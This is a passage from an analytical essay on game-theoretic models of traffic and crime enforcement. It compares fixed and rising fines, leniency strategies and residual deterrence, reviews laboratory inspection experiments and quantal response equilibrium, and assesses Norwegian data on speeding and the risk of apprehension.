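*Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists' Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) compares fixed and rising fines for cyclists who break traffic rules, for example by running red lights. In the model, the police collect the fine, pay for each check, and lose public image when a violation goes unpunished. In one set of runs, a violation is worth 50 to the cyclist, a check costs the police 30, and the image loss is 20. The rising fine is a starting amount multiplied by 1 + *x*, where *x* is the share of cyclists who violate, so it doubles if everybody violates.

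The fixed fines in the next table are the ones that the published rates imply, and each starting amount is half the fixed fine beside it. For the fixed fines, the rates are the centres of endless cycles:

| Fixed fine | Violations | Checks | Starting amount of rising fine | Violations | Checks | Fine once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 38% | 83% | 30 | 67% | 100% | 50 |
| 80 | 30% | 63% | 40 | 40% | 90% | 56 |
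| 100 | 25% | 50% | 50 | 34% | 74% | 67 |

The simulations with rising fines settled after 70 to 110 simulated days, as expected from the equations. But in every row they settled at a higher violation rate than the centre of the cycle under the fixed fine. This doesn't count against rising fines, because the cyclists ended up paying less per violation than under the fixed fine. A rising fine that started at 80 would reach 100 at a violation rate of 25 per cent and settle exactly at the centre of the last row's cycle.

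Higher fines reduced violations under both systems, whereas Bjørnskau and Elvik found that fines make no difference. Tang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the police in their own model gain from the fines, and the formulas support this explanation.

They also tried three shapes for the rising fine. The one that rises steeply at first and then levels off produced the fewest violations, 31 per cent. They concluded that a penalty should be strict at the beginning and relax later. However, that fine is higher than the other two at every violation rate between zero and 100 per cent, so the result could be due to its size rather than its shape.

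Zuo, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Online ride-hailing regulation*, simulated a larger system with three populations. Platforms supervise their drivers or neglect to, drivers operate legally or illegally, and passengers report abuses or don't. The government fines platforms and drivers and rewards good conduct. A driver who operates illegally gains an extra 5 and faces a government fine of 3.5, and regulation fails 40 per cent of the time. A platform that neglects supervision gains 6, saves 2 in costs and faces a fine of 4.

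Without a government, all three populations ended in the worst state, with negligent platforms, illegal driving and no reports. With fixed fines, the system fluctuated. Raising the platforms' fine from 4 to 8 and the drivers' fine from 3.5 to 6.5 hardly changed overall behaviour, but made the swings larger and more frequent. In the two-player formula, higher fines also make the cycles somewhat faster, by about 6 per cent if the fine in the running example doubles.

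When fines depended on how often platforms and drivers broke the rules, three very different starting points led to the same final state, in which 64 per cent of platforms supervised their drivers, 57 per cent of drivers operated legally and 69 per cent of passengers reported abuses. So 43 per cent of drivers were still breaking the rules. Higher initial fines, which also rose with violations, improved on this.

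Both studies are simulations, and neither uses measured payoffs. Zuo and colleagues say they chose values to show the direction of change, not to represent actual costs. The simulations confirm that a rising fine can damp cycles in equations of this type, including a system too large to solve by hand. They don't show that cyclists or drivers would behave as the equations predict.

### What would make a rising fine hard to apply

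Drivers have to know the current fine. Tang and colleagues propose telling cyclists the fine through phone apps. They planned a survey and a bicycle simulator study, then a comparison of the two systems on two roads at Nantong University in China, and finally a trial with the city's police.

The fine also has to respond quickly to changes in violations. Suppose it rises by 2 for each percentage point increase in the violation rate, and drivers and police adjust at the speed that gave a 46-week cycle. Small swings then die out only if the violation rate used to set the fine is less than about eight weeks old. With a longer delay, the fine peaks when speeding has already fallen and is low when speeding picks up again, which makes the swings grow. A fine that parliament revised each year using the previous year's figures would probably do more harm than a fixed one.

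The police would also need a good measure of violations. The number of tickets is unsuitable because it doubles when patrols double, even if nobody drives differently. The share of randomly checked drivers who were speeding would be better, and roadside sensors that record every car would be better still.

Another objection is that fines tied to the overall violation rate are unfair. Two drivers who go equally fast on the same road, a month apart, would pay different fines because of what other people did. Fines that rise with a driver's own record avoid this objection, but they can't replace fines tied to the overall rate because they don't go up for everybody when speeding becomes more common.

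### Leniency as a reward

Police and drivers meet repeatedly, so the police can also make future checks depend on how people drive now. *A game theoretic approach to lowering incentives to violate speed limits*, by Sutela and Lindström, looks for a carrot-and-stick strategy of this kind for Finland, using payoffs from Elvik's work on Norway. Speeding is worth 50 to a driver without enforcement and −300 with it, and complying is worth −50 either way. The police lose 10,000 per period if they enforce, and 20,000 if they don't and drivers speed. In the mixed equilibrium, drivers speed half the time and the police enforce two sevenths of the time.

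The police reward drivers by not enforcing while speeding stays within a tolerated share of trips. If speeding exceeds that share, they enforce for a set number of periods, during which drivers comply, and then stop enforcing again.

A tolerated share of zero doesn't work. Drivers who comply get −50 whether or not the police are out, so a period of enforcement doesn't make them worse off, and they might as well speed whenever they can.

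With a positive share and one period of punishment, the drivers can break the bargain by speeding on every trip in one period, waiting out the punishment in the next, and starting again. If they are patient, meaning that they care about later periods almost as much as the current one, this is as good for them as always speeding on half of their trips. The tolerated share therefore has to be above one half to keep them in the bargain. But at that level the police lose more than 10,000 per period, and would do better to enforce permanently.

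Longer punishments solve this problem. If the police punish for two periods, drivers who break the bargain can speed only one period in three, so a tolerated share just above a third is enough. With three periods of punishment, the threshold falls to a quarter. (The paper gives 20 per cent for three periods, but its formula gives 25.) At a tolerated share of one third, the police need not carry out any checks, and average payoffs are about −17 for drivers and −6,700 for the police, both better than the −50 and −10,000 in the mixed equilibrium.

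This is a Nash equilibrium, but Sutela and Lindström show that it isn't subgame perfect, which would require each side's plan to remain its best response even after someone has departed from the plan. Once the punishment begins, drivers comply, and the police spend 10,000 per period to catch nobody. The police would rather not carry out the punishment, and drivers who foresee this have no reason to keep to the tolerated share. Sutela and Lindström's remedy is either outside money that the police receive only after drivers break the bargain and may spend only on enforcement, or a legal duty to carry out the punishment. Both are forms of commitment, so the police still need a way to commit even when the game is repeated.

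The strategy also requires drivers to know, in each period, whether the police are enforcing and how much speeding they will tolerate. Sutela and Lindström admit that the assumption of perfect information is less believable for drivers than for the police, who have statistics.

A more serious difficulty is that they treat drivers as one group, or as a single driver playing against the police. Suppose 1,000 drivers share a road and the police tolerate speeding on a third of trips. One driver who starts speeding on every trip raises the overall share by less than a tenth of a percentage point and triggers no punishment. Every other driver can reason the same way, and then the bargain breaks down. It might hold with a haulage company that owns most of the trucks on a route, because the company would bear the punishment for its own excess speeding.

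### Police who plan ahead

Patience can help the police even if drivers don't bargain or think about the future. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) models one forward-looking inspector and a large population of offenders who consider only the present and aren't fully rational. The inspector gets the same payoff as one who could commit to an inspection rate.

The running example suggests why. Suppose drivers copy whoever is doing better, and the police choose their enforcement rate with the long run in mind. As long as speeding neither dies out nor becomes universal, the police must check 20 per cent of drivers on average, by the same argument as before. A similar calculation shows that the share of drivers they catch averages 0.2 times the average violation rate, however they time the checks. If each violation does harm *h*, the police's average payoff per driver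 is

$$(8-h)\,\bar{x}-2$$

where *x̄* is the average violation rate.

When the harm from a violation is 50, the police want the average violation rate to be as low as possible. They can check heavily until few people speed, then keep speeding low by checking about one driver in five. Their payoff is then close to −2, which is what they would get by committing to deterrence. Short-sighted police would stop checking as soon as the violation rate fell below 25 per cent.

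With a harm of only 4, the formula gives the best result when speeding is as common as possible. Patient police let it spread to nearly everybody and keep it there with one check per five drivers, for a payoff close to 2. Short-sighted police would start adding patrols once more than a quarter of drivers were speeding. In a working paper with the same title, Andreozzi (2008) likewise found that a forward-looking inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one.

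Drivers only need to notice whether they and the people they copy have gained from speeding. They don't have to hear or believe an announcement. The police have a harder task because they must keep paying for patrols that find few offenders, as they would under commitment.

In *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* (Özdoğan and Barlo, 2021), the agent is unsure what type of regulator it faces, and one possible type behaves in a fixed way regardless of its interests. A patient regulator facing short-sighted agents can then use its reputation to prevent bad behaviour in the long run at no cost, whereas the patient police above keep spending 2 per driver. The result holds only for suitable payoffs and monitoring, so the difference comes partly from what the agents can see.

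### Convictions that deter for a while

A reputation for enforcement can also fade and return, as in Dilmé and Garrett's model, where enforcement has a start-up cost and the public sees only convictions. The term "residual deterrence" comes from the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and means a fall in offending that outlasts the enforcement that caused it.

Suppose that starting up costs the police 25, and that they are very patient. With the other numbers of the running example, a conviction leads to this pattern:

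| Periods since the conviction | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 and later, until the next conviction | 67% |

Police who are already inspecting have a reason to continue through the quiet spell, because if they stop, they will incur the start-up cost of 25 again when they resume. The spell is just long enough to make continuing and stopping equally good for them. For patient police, its length in periods is roughly the start-up cost divided by the cost of a check, rounded down to a whole number. Here the ratio is 2.5, so the spell lasts about two periods.

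A conviction occurs every ten periods on average, and drivers speed half the time. If the fine doubles, convictions occur only every 17.5 periods on average, and speeding rises to 57 per cent. If the start-up cost falls from 25 to 10 instead, speeding drops from 50 to 31 per cent. Dilmé and Garrett prove that, in general, a lower start-up cost reduces offending in the long run. A permanent traffic unit might lower this cost, since nobody has to assemble and train it again for each campaign.

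In this version all drivers gain the same amount from speeding, and the chance of a check is 20 per cent in every period, including the quiet ones. Drivers are therefore always indifferent between speeding and slowing down. They slow down only because the equilibrium requires it, not because of anything they have learned from the conviction.

The later version by Dilmé and Garrett is more convincing, because drivers' gains differ and their beliefs change. After a conviction, each period without another one makes drivers less sure that the police are still inspecting. Suppose that gains are spread evenly from 0 to 40, the fine is 100, and drivers start with a belief of 35 per cent. If the police don't stop or start inspecting in the meantime, Bayes' rule gives:

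| Periods since the conviction | Perceived chance of a check | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 13% |
| 2 | 32% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 32% |
| 4 | 21% | 49% |

The belief falls slowly at first, because a period without a conviction is weak evidence about the police when most drivers comply anyway. As more drivers speed, the absence of convictions becomes stronger evidence and the belief falls faster. At some point speeding is common enough that the police are willing to start inspecting again.

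The police in these examples want convictions. If they instead care only about preventing offences, a check in the model has no immediate benefit to them, because it catches the offender after the offence. They may still inspect, because offences drop for a while after a conviction. But there is also an equilibrium in which drivers ignore convictions, so the police never inspect. What drivers and police expect of each other determines which of the two equilibria a town ends up in.

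Several findings fit the pattern. Dilmé and Garrett cite studies in which bread manufacturers lowered their mark-ups after price-fixing prosecutions, paper mills polluted less after fines against nearby mills, and drink driving fell after police crackdowns. But a simpler explanation would also fit these cases. People may give too much weight to recent events and then forget them.

The assumption that drivers see convictions and nothing else is doubtful for speeding. Drivers also see patrols at the roadside and other cars speeding past without being stopped. Dilmé and Garrett extend the model to include noisy signals of both kinds and find that periods of low offending can still occur. And drivers do not see every conviction, since most tickets are private and a driver hears only about those of friends and colleagues.

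The number of drivers matters even more. With one driver per period, a period without a conviction may only mean the driver complied. If 1,000 drivers use a road every day and 13 per cent of them speed, a patrol that checks every car will write about 130 tickets a day. After one day without tickets, anybody who could see the daily total would know the patrol had gone, and deterrence would end by the next morning.

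## Comparing the equilibrium with behaviour in laboratory experiments

On a real road, nobody knows exactly what speeding is worth to each driver or what a catch is worth to the police. If the violation rate differs from *k*/*r*, either the theory or the values used for *k* and *r* could be wrong. In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs, pay subjects in cash for their choices, and record every violation, including those that no inspector caught. They can also raise the fine without changing anything else. But they can't control how subjects feel about risk, or about taking something that belongs to someone else.

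### Raising the punishment for theft

Tsebelis's claim that a higher fine leaves violations unchanged is well suited to a laboratory test. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested it on 196 subjects, using theft instead of speeding. Subjects first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became potential thieves and the other half inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 periods. In each period a computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, in which case the victim lost 10 points and the thief gained 5. Each inspector could pay 5 points to find out whether one of the potential thieves had stolen, and received 10 points if so.

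A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half. Five sessions began with the low punishment and five with the high one, so that a change over time wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the punishment. The victim's loss doesn't alter the equilibrium, because victims can't avoid it by choosing differently. In equilibrium, subjects steal 50 per cent (5/10) of the time under both punishments. Inspectors inspect 83 per cent (5/6) of the time under the low punishment and 20 per cent (5/25) under the high one.

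Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give the observed rates. The ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 periods in each phase:

| Punishment | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, periods 1–15 | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 25, periods 16–30 | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
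| 25, periods 1–15 | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 6, periods 16–30 | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Theft and inspection rates were both lower under the high punishment, whichever punishment came first. Rauhut's conference slides on the experiment (2006) put the average difference at 21 percentage points for theft and 15 for inspection. The theory correctly predicted that inspectors would inspect less, but it predicted a fall of 63 points. It wrongly predicted that thieves would not react.

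These two errors are connected. Inspectors did not reduce inspections enough to offset the harsher punishment, so the expected punishment for a theft rose from about 3.4 points to about 10. In equilibrium it would have been 5 under both punishments, equal to the gain from a theft. Thieves therefore gained points on average under the low punishment and lost points under the high one.

Inspectors also had little reason to adjust. Each of their points was worth 2 cents, compared with 10 cents for the potential thieves. At the theft rates observed under the high punishment, inspectors lost an average of about half a point, or one cent, per inspection. They might have responded more if their stakes had been higher.

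The results are somewhat less certain than the statistics suggest. Rauhut and Junker account for each subject making 30 decisions, but not for subjects in the same session reacting to one another. A stricter analysis would treat each of the ten sessions as a single observation. Even so, the observed rates are so far from 83 and 20 per cent that the inspection prediction would be hard to defend.

### Rewards, bonuses and bribes

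In equilibrium, a higher punishment should change only what inspectors do, and a higher reward for inspectors should change only what thieves do. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested the second prediction with 200 subjects in a similar theft game. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft, as predicted, but inspectors also inspected more, contrary to the prediction. In both experiments, subjects responded to their own payoffs as well as to the other side's behaviour.

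*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compares fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for following it. In the standard analysis of the game, fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. Fines can have this effect in equilibrium if the authority keeps the money, as the Munich transport authority did.

The effect of bonuses is more surprising. Suppose the police in the running example pay 10 to every driver whom they check and find complying. Checking a compliant driver now costs them 20 instead of 10, so they need more violators to break even:

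$$x^*=\frac{10+10}{40+10}=0.4$$

The bonus raises the violation rate from 25 to 40 per cent. The enforcement rate falls from 20 to about 18 per cent, because drivers now have a little more to gain from complying when there is a check.

In the experiment, fines deterred violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicted. People's response to their own payoffs could explain the difference. This response adds to the effect of a fine but works against the predicted effect of a bonus, since a bonus makes compliance more attractive.

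*Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption* (Spengler, 2014) reports a small pilot of a bribery game much like the three-player one described earlier. Subjects set the probability of each action with sliders, so they didn't have to randomise in their heads. The theory again predicted that a higher penalty for the briber would lead to more completed deals, and a higher penalty for the official to fewer. The average probability of each action moved in the predicted direction but not by the predicted amount, and the results suggested that raising either penalty might reduce corruption. Behaviour was closer to equilibrium in the session where subjects had more time and could use pen and paper, but there were only two sessions, so other differences between them could also be responsible.

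### Looking for cycles in the data

The averages could hide regular swings around the equilibrium, which are hard to tell from chance in a small group. If four drivers each speed independently with probability 0.25, then in about a third of rounds none of them speeds, and in about a quarter at least two do.

If everybody chose at random with the equilibrium probabilities, the two rates would vary without turning one way more often than the other. But players who react to each other should produce more anticlockwise than clockwise moves in the speeding game. Researchers can test this by calculating where groups moved next, on average, from each combination of rates and checking whether these moves form a circle.

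Xu and Wang (2010), in *Social Spiral Pattern in Experimental 2x2 Games*, did this with data from two earlier sets of experiments and found such a rotation. One data set came from Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, who had designed twelve games with only a mixed equilibrium. *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* (2012) describes the experiment and compares the cycles in these games with the replicator dynamics. The experiment had 864 subjects in 108 groups, each consisting of two populations of four people who played 200 rounds against randomly chosen opponents.

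Another test uses an experiment by Ken Binmore and colleagues in which 13 groups of 12 people played a game whose payoffs changed during the session. *Evolutionary Rotation in Switching Incentive Zero-Sum Games* (2012) reports that the measured direction and strength of the rotation agreed with the predictions of evolutionary game theory. This is better evidence than a rotation in a single game, because a habit such as switching actions every few rounds wouldn't explain why the rotation depended on the payoffs.

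Cycles also occur in rock-paper-scissors. Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins found cycles when subjects could change their actions at any time, and asked whether they would disappear if everyone had to choose simultaneously. Xu and Wang (2012), in *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?*, found that the cycles persisted, even though subjects learned only the result of their own game after each round.

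The rotation seen in the laboratory is an average over many irregular moves, not a neat loop. In Rauhut's experiments, the theft and inspection rates mostly drifted. His slides report that in the sessions that began with the low punishment, theft rose by about 19 percentage points and inspection by about 10 over each 15-period phase. Theft was moving away from its equilibrium rate under the low punishment, and inspection was moving away from its own under the high punishment. In the sessions that began with the high punishment, theft showed no trend. Fifteen periods may have been too few for a full cycle, since Rauhut found that subjects learned slowly.

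Subjects can play closer to equilibrium if they know more. Spengler describes an experiment by Robert Bloomfield (1994) in which subjects chose their own probabilities for 70 rounds. They moved towards the equilibrium when Bloomfield publicly disclosed how players were doing, but did not clearly do so when he withheld this information. Drivers usually have less information than either group.

### Quantal response equilibrium

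Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to explain why subjects often depart from Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but they sometimes make mistakes. They correctly anticipate how often the other side makes each choice, including the mistaken ones. According to *From rationality to cooperativeness*, an article on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, quantal response equilibrium generally fits experimental data better than Nash equilibrium does.

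The usual version applies the logistic formula for smoothed best responses to both sides at once:

$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(g-py)}},\qquad y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(rx-k)}}$$

The precision λ is 1/*T*, where *T* is the noise in the earlier formula. As λ grows, the two rates in the speeding game approach the Nash equilibrium. At a precision of 0.1, a person choosing between two actions picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 10 more, and 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 20 more.

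We can solve the running example at this precision by guessing what share of drivers speed, working out how often the police would check in response, and then working out how many drivers would speed given those checks. If the guess is 10 per cent, a check loses 6 on average, so the police check 35.4 per cent of drivers. Speeding then loses 15.4 on average, so 17.6 per cent of drivers speed, which is more than the guess. If the guess is 15 per cent, the police check 40.1 per cent of drivers and only 11.8 per cent speed, which is less than the guess. The guess and the result match at 13.4 per cent.

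| | Fine of 100 | Fine of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, Nash | 25% | 25% |
| Violation rate, quantal response | 13.4% | 2.3% |
| Enforcement rate, Nash | 20% | 10% |
| Enforcement rate, quantal response | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| Average payoff from speeding, quantal response | −18.6 | −37.5 |
| Average payoff from a check, quantal response | −4.6 | −9.1 |

Doubling the fine now reduces violations from about 13 per cent to about 2 per cent, while enforcement falls only from about 39 to 29 per cent. The police can't cut their checks much further. They lose 10 when they check needlessly, but at this precision they still check 27 per cent of the time even if nobody speeds. A driver's expected loss from a fine of 200 is therefore at least 54, far more than the gain of 20 from speeding.

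The calculation also reproduces the direction of the other laboratory results. If the fine stays at 100 and the reward for a catch doubles to 80, violations fall from 13 to 9 per cent and enforcement rises from 39 to 43 per cent. Both changes are in the same direction as in Rauhut's experiment on inspectors' incentives. A bonus of 10 for compliant drivers raises violations by 9 percentage points, compared with 15 in Nash equilibrium.

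It doesn't fit the size of every effect, though. With the payoffs of the punishment experiment, a precision of 0.1 per point gives these rates:

| | Theft | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Low punishment, quantal response | 55% | 51% |
| Low punishment, observed average | about 65% | about 56% |
| High punishment, quantal response | 34% | 46% |
| High punishment, observed average | about 45% | about 41% |

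The model correctly predicts a 21-point fall in theft, but it predicts only a 5-point fall in inspection, when the actual fall was 15 points. With a precision of 0.2, it predicts the right fall in inspection but a 31-point fall in theft. Allowing each side its own precision would improve the fit, but a model with more adjustable numbers is easier to fit to any data.

Rauhut and Junker simulated agents who remember every inspection or theft they have encountered. In one version, the agents misjudge how often the other side steals or inspects. If their estimates are pure guesses, the theft rate becomes *g*/*p* and the inspection rate 1 − *k*/*r*, so each side responds only to its own payoffs. In the running example, a fifth of drivers would speed and the police would check three quarters of all drivers. In another version, the agents' decisions are partly random, which pulls both rates towards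 one half. Only this version matched the experiment, with about half of each decision left to chance.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. This reverses the usual argument that only rational criminals respond to punishment. Their evidence fits the conclusion, but they admit that the results depend on the kind of randomness they chose. They also compared only models in which people make random errors.

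Zhuang, Di and Wu (2014) point out in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory* that a quantal response equilibrium need not be stable either. In the running example, if both sides fully respond to last week's rates, small swings grow when the fine is 100 and die out when it is 200.

### What offenders expect from a higher sanction

Correct expectations are a strong assumption. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured expectations directly in an online experiment with 675 subjects in groups of three. An offender could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. An enforcer chose a detection probability between 25 and 85 per cent, with higher probabilities costing more. The sanction ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. In some groups a subject chose it, and in others a computer drew it at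 random.

Offenders saw the sanction but not the detection probability. Before deciding whether to take the money, they stated which probability they expected at each possible sanction, and could earn 2,000 points for a correct answer.

Enforcers chose higher detection probabilities at higher sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, but the sanction had no effect on their choice when the computer drew it. Offenders expected about the same detection probability at every sanction in both cases.

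The enforcers' behaviour looks like the opposite of what Rauhut found, but the incentives were different. Enforcers in this game got no reward for catching anyone, so those who cared only about money would always have chosen the lowest probability. Those who chose a higher one may have wanted to protect the donation. At a sanction of 100, taking the money pays on average even if detection is 85 per cent likely, whereas at 1,900 a detection probability of 55 per cent is enough to make taking it unprofitable. However, the same would be true if the sanction were drawn at random, so enforcers must also have reacted to somebody having chosen it.

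The offenders' beliefs matter more for traffic fines. In Tsebelis's account, drivers go back to speeding after a fine rises because the police check less. Drivers who don't infer the drop in checks from the higher fine have to learn of it from experience, and until they do, the higher fine deters them. Subjects in Rauhut's experiment saw only what their own inspector did in each period, so some of the fall in theft could have been temporary for the same reason.

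### Risk, conscience and other explanations

Dislike of risk alone doesn't explain why a higher fine deters people. Suppose a loss of 80 feels to drivers like a loss of 160. They are then indifferent between violating and complying at an enforcement rate of 20/180, or 11 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. The violation rate is still 25 per cent, because it depends only on the police's payoffs. If the fine doubles, even fewer checks are enough to deter these drivers, and in Nash equilibrium the police make even fewer.

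Guilt has the same limitation. If breaking the rule costs every driver 5 in guilt, the gain falls to 15 and the enforcement rate to 15 per cent, but violations stay at 25 per cent. Adding a minority of drivers who never speed doesn't change the violation rate either, as in Andreozzi's model with cautious players. Guilt also seems unable to explain the results of Rauhut's experiments, since it should reduce stealing, but subjects stole more often than the quantal response calculation predicts. Some may have stolen in anger after being stolen from.

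Similar behaviour appears in games without any rule to break, where neither guilt nor respect for the law can explain it. Spengler describes an experiment by Jack Ochs (1995) in which subjects filled ten boxes with actions and a computer then picked from them at random. When Ochs raised the payoff of one action for the first player, that player generally chose it more often, although its equilibrium probability did not change.

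The response to one's own payoffs isn't universal, however. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* reports an experiment in which one player wants to match the other's choice, the other wants to avoid a match, and one payoff is unusually large. Play was much closer to equilibrium than in earlier studies, and players who could earn the large payoff didn't strongly favour the action that could earn it. A quantal response model in which players also enjoy their opponent's losses fitted the data best. The article mentions two other proposed explanations for the earlier results: concern for other people's payoffs, and dislike of not knowing the odds of an opponent's choice.

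Spite or a sense of justice could also make inspectors value a catch more when the punishment is harsher. The reward *r* would then rise with the fine, and violations would fall even in Nash equilibrium. But the equilibrium inspection rate under Rauhut's high punishment would still be only 20 per cent, and inspectors in the experiment inspected about twice that often.

Ishikawa and Fontanari's explanation relies on chance in small populations, where a high fine makes crime likely to die out. This doesn't match the experiments either, because theft became less common under the high punishment but was still widespread.

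Quantal response does not easily explain the behaviour of individual subjects. If everybody had the same payoffs and tendency to err, all potential thieves would steal about equally often in the long run, but Rauhut and Junker found large and lasting differences between people. Their estimates imply that if a typical subject steals half the time, someone one standard deviation above the average steals about 75 per cent of the time, and someone one below about 25 per cent. Much of what looks like error in the group averages may therefore come from differences in attitudes or beliefs.

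Multiplying all payoffs by ten would help distinguish these explanations. The Nash equilibrium would stay the same. If the precision per point also stayed the same, quantal response would predict that violations in the running example rise from 13 to 22 per cent and checks fall from 39 to 21 per cent, because mistakes would lose players more points. If guilt or a fondness for catching people were still worth the same number of points, it would matter less relative to the larger payoffs.

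Experimenters could also replace the inspector with a computer that inspects at a known, fixed rate, so that subjects have no opponent to predict. They could use separate lotteries to measure how much each subject dislikes risk. A subject who accepts a gamble in a lottery but refuses the same gamble when it involves theft probably objects to stealing. One who steals only some of the time at the same odds is more likely to be choosing with error.

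## Predicting and testing enforcement rates on real roads

Researchers who study real roads have to make do with roadside counters, records of fines and surveys of drivers. Most of the direct tests of the speeding game come from Norway. In 1992 the transport researchers Bjørnskau and Elvik published a game between drivers and police under the title *Can road traffic law enforcement permanently reduce the number of accidents?* Like Tsebelis, they let the police react to drivers, and their model led to four predictions:

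- Most increases in enforcement have no lasting effect on driving or on accidents.
- Higher fines and longer prison sentences don't change how people drive.
- Higher penalties lead the police to enforce less.
- Enforcement can have lasting effects if cameras do the checking, or if chance decides where patrols go instead of police estimates of where they will find violations.

Bjørnskau and Elvik thought that the studies available at the time supported the model, but that cameras and random patrols would both be hard to introduce.

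In the model, drivers slow down in response to patrols, and the police then cut back. A test therefore has to measure how each side responds to the other. If only drivers respond, extra patrols can keep speeds down for as long as somebody pays for them.

### How often speeding drivers get caught

*Oppdagelsesrisiko for trafikkforseelser* (Elvik 2024), a report for the Norwegian transport ministry, measures the risk of apprehension as detected violations per million kilometres driven in violation. Roadside counters record the share of vehicles that exceed the speed limit, and multiplying this share by the total kilometres driven gives the kilometres driven over the limit. In 2006, Norwegians drove 21,595 million kilometres over the limit, and police and cameras caught 235,834 speeders, so the risk was 10.92 per million kilometres.

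From 2006 to 2022, the risk of being caught speeding in Norway was 10.60 detections per million kilometres, or about one every 94,000 kilometres. Elvik (2025), in *Risk of apprehension for road traffic law violations in Norway*, calculates that an average driver could speed on every trip for about eight to ten years before getting caught.

These averages include a lot of very slight speeding, which the police rarely punish. Drivers 11 to 15.9 km/h over the limit faced a risk of about 26 on roads with limits of 70 km/h or more, and about 48 on slower roads. For drivers more than 35 km/h over an 80 km/h limit, the risk in 2022 was 184.

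The risk of apprehension differs from the enforcement rate *y*. At a risk of 10.6 per million kilometres, a driver who speeds for 20 kilometres has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of being caught. In the running example the chance is 1 in 5, so if Norwegian drivers are close to indifferent, their fines must be very large compared with what they gain from speeding on a single trip.

The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Norwegian police checked about 1.78 million drivers in 2010 and about 660,000 in 2023, although they changed their counting method in 2020. Over roughly the same period, the risk of apprehension for speeding rose. Elvik attributes this to the police now aiming their checks better.

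### Drivers respond to the risk, but only slightly

Elvik first tested the game on Norwegian data for 2004 to 2013, in *Speed enforcement in Norway* (2015). One equation modelled the causes of changes in the violation rate, and another the causes of changes in enforcement. Drivers violated less when the risk of being caught rose. The police seemed to enforce more after violations rose, as the game predicts, but this result wasn't statistically significant. Elvik warned that a rigorous test is difficult because some variables are unreliable and because drivers and police influence each other.

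The 2024 report repeats the analysis with better data. It uses 96 data points, from sixteen year-to-year changes for two groups of speed limits and three levels of speeding. The equation also controls for the year, the speed limit, the level of speeding, the fuel price and the value of fines after inflation. Elvik estimates that the elasticity of violations with respect to the risk is about −0.10, so a 10 per cent increase in the risk goes with about 1 per cent fewer violations. Doubling the risk would reduce violations by about 7 per cent.

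In 2022, 37.3 per cent of traffic was over the limit, and the government wanted to reduce this to 28 per cent. Elvik calculates that the risk of being caught would have to rise to about 15 times its current level, which he calls unrealistic. This estimate is very uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the elasticity implies an increase of anywhere from fivefold to several thousandfold. Even a fivefold increase is far outside the yearly changes in the data, which ranged from a fall of about 25 per cent to a rise of about 35 per cent. According to *Virkninger på antall drepte eller hardt skadde i trafikken* (Elvik, 2025), 38.1 per cent of traffic is still over the limit, and the target date is now 2030.

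A small response is plausible in itself. The Belgian radar announcements, for example, imply an elasticity no larger than −0.05 on the A10 motorway.

Higher fines went with slightly more speeding in the Norwegian data, but the estimate could easily be due to chance. This agrees with the prediction that fines make no difference, but only weakly supports it, because the confidence interval includes an elasticity of −0.09, almost as large as the estimated response to the risk. The government also left the fines unchanged from 2005 to 2017, so for most of the period their real value changed only through inflation.

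The effect of fuel prices fits the game less well. When fuel became 10 per cent more expensive, violations fell by about 1.2 per cent. Expensive fuel reduces the gain from speeding, which in the mixed equilibrium should lower enforcement and leave violations unchanged. Drivers may have reacted before the police did. The result is also less certain than it looks, because the data contain only sixteen yearly changes in the fuel price, each of which enters Elvik's equation six times.

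### Violations on both sides of the equation

The estimated response to the risk has a more serious problem, because violations are both the outcome in the equation and part of the divisor in the risk. If the counters overstate speeding one year, violations appear to rise and the risk appears to fall, although nobody has driven or patrolled differently. When the error disappears the next year, both changes reverse.

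Real changes in speeding can have the same effect. If good weather raises speeding by 10 per cent and the police write as many tickets as before, the risk per kilometre falls by about 9 per cent. An analyst might conclude that drivers sped more because the risk fell, when in fact the risk fell because they sped more. If yearly changes in speeding and in tickets are unrelated, the estimated elasticity will be about

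$$-\frac{\text{variance of changes in speeding}}{\text{variance of changes in speeding}+\text{variance of changes in tickets}}$$

Suppose speeding typically changes by 4 per cent a year and the number of tickets by 12 per cent, which roughly fits the ranges in Elvik's data. The formula then gives −16/(16 + 144), or −0.10. This is the same as Elvik's estimate, even though drivers in this example don't respond to enforcement.

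The problem would be smaller if tickets rose in proportion to speeding, as they should when a fixed number of patrols watch the road. Real changes in speeding would then leave the calculated risk unchanged, and only measurement errors would create a false link. But Elvik argues that the risk is so low that the number of tickets depends on how much the police check, not on how much people speed. If so, the false link is not reduced at all.

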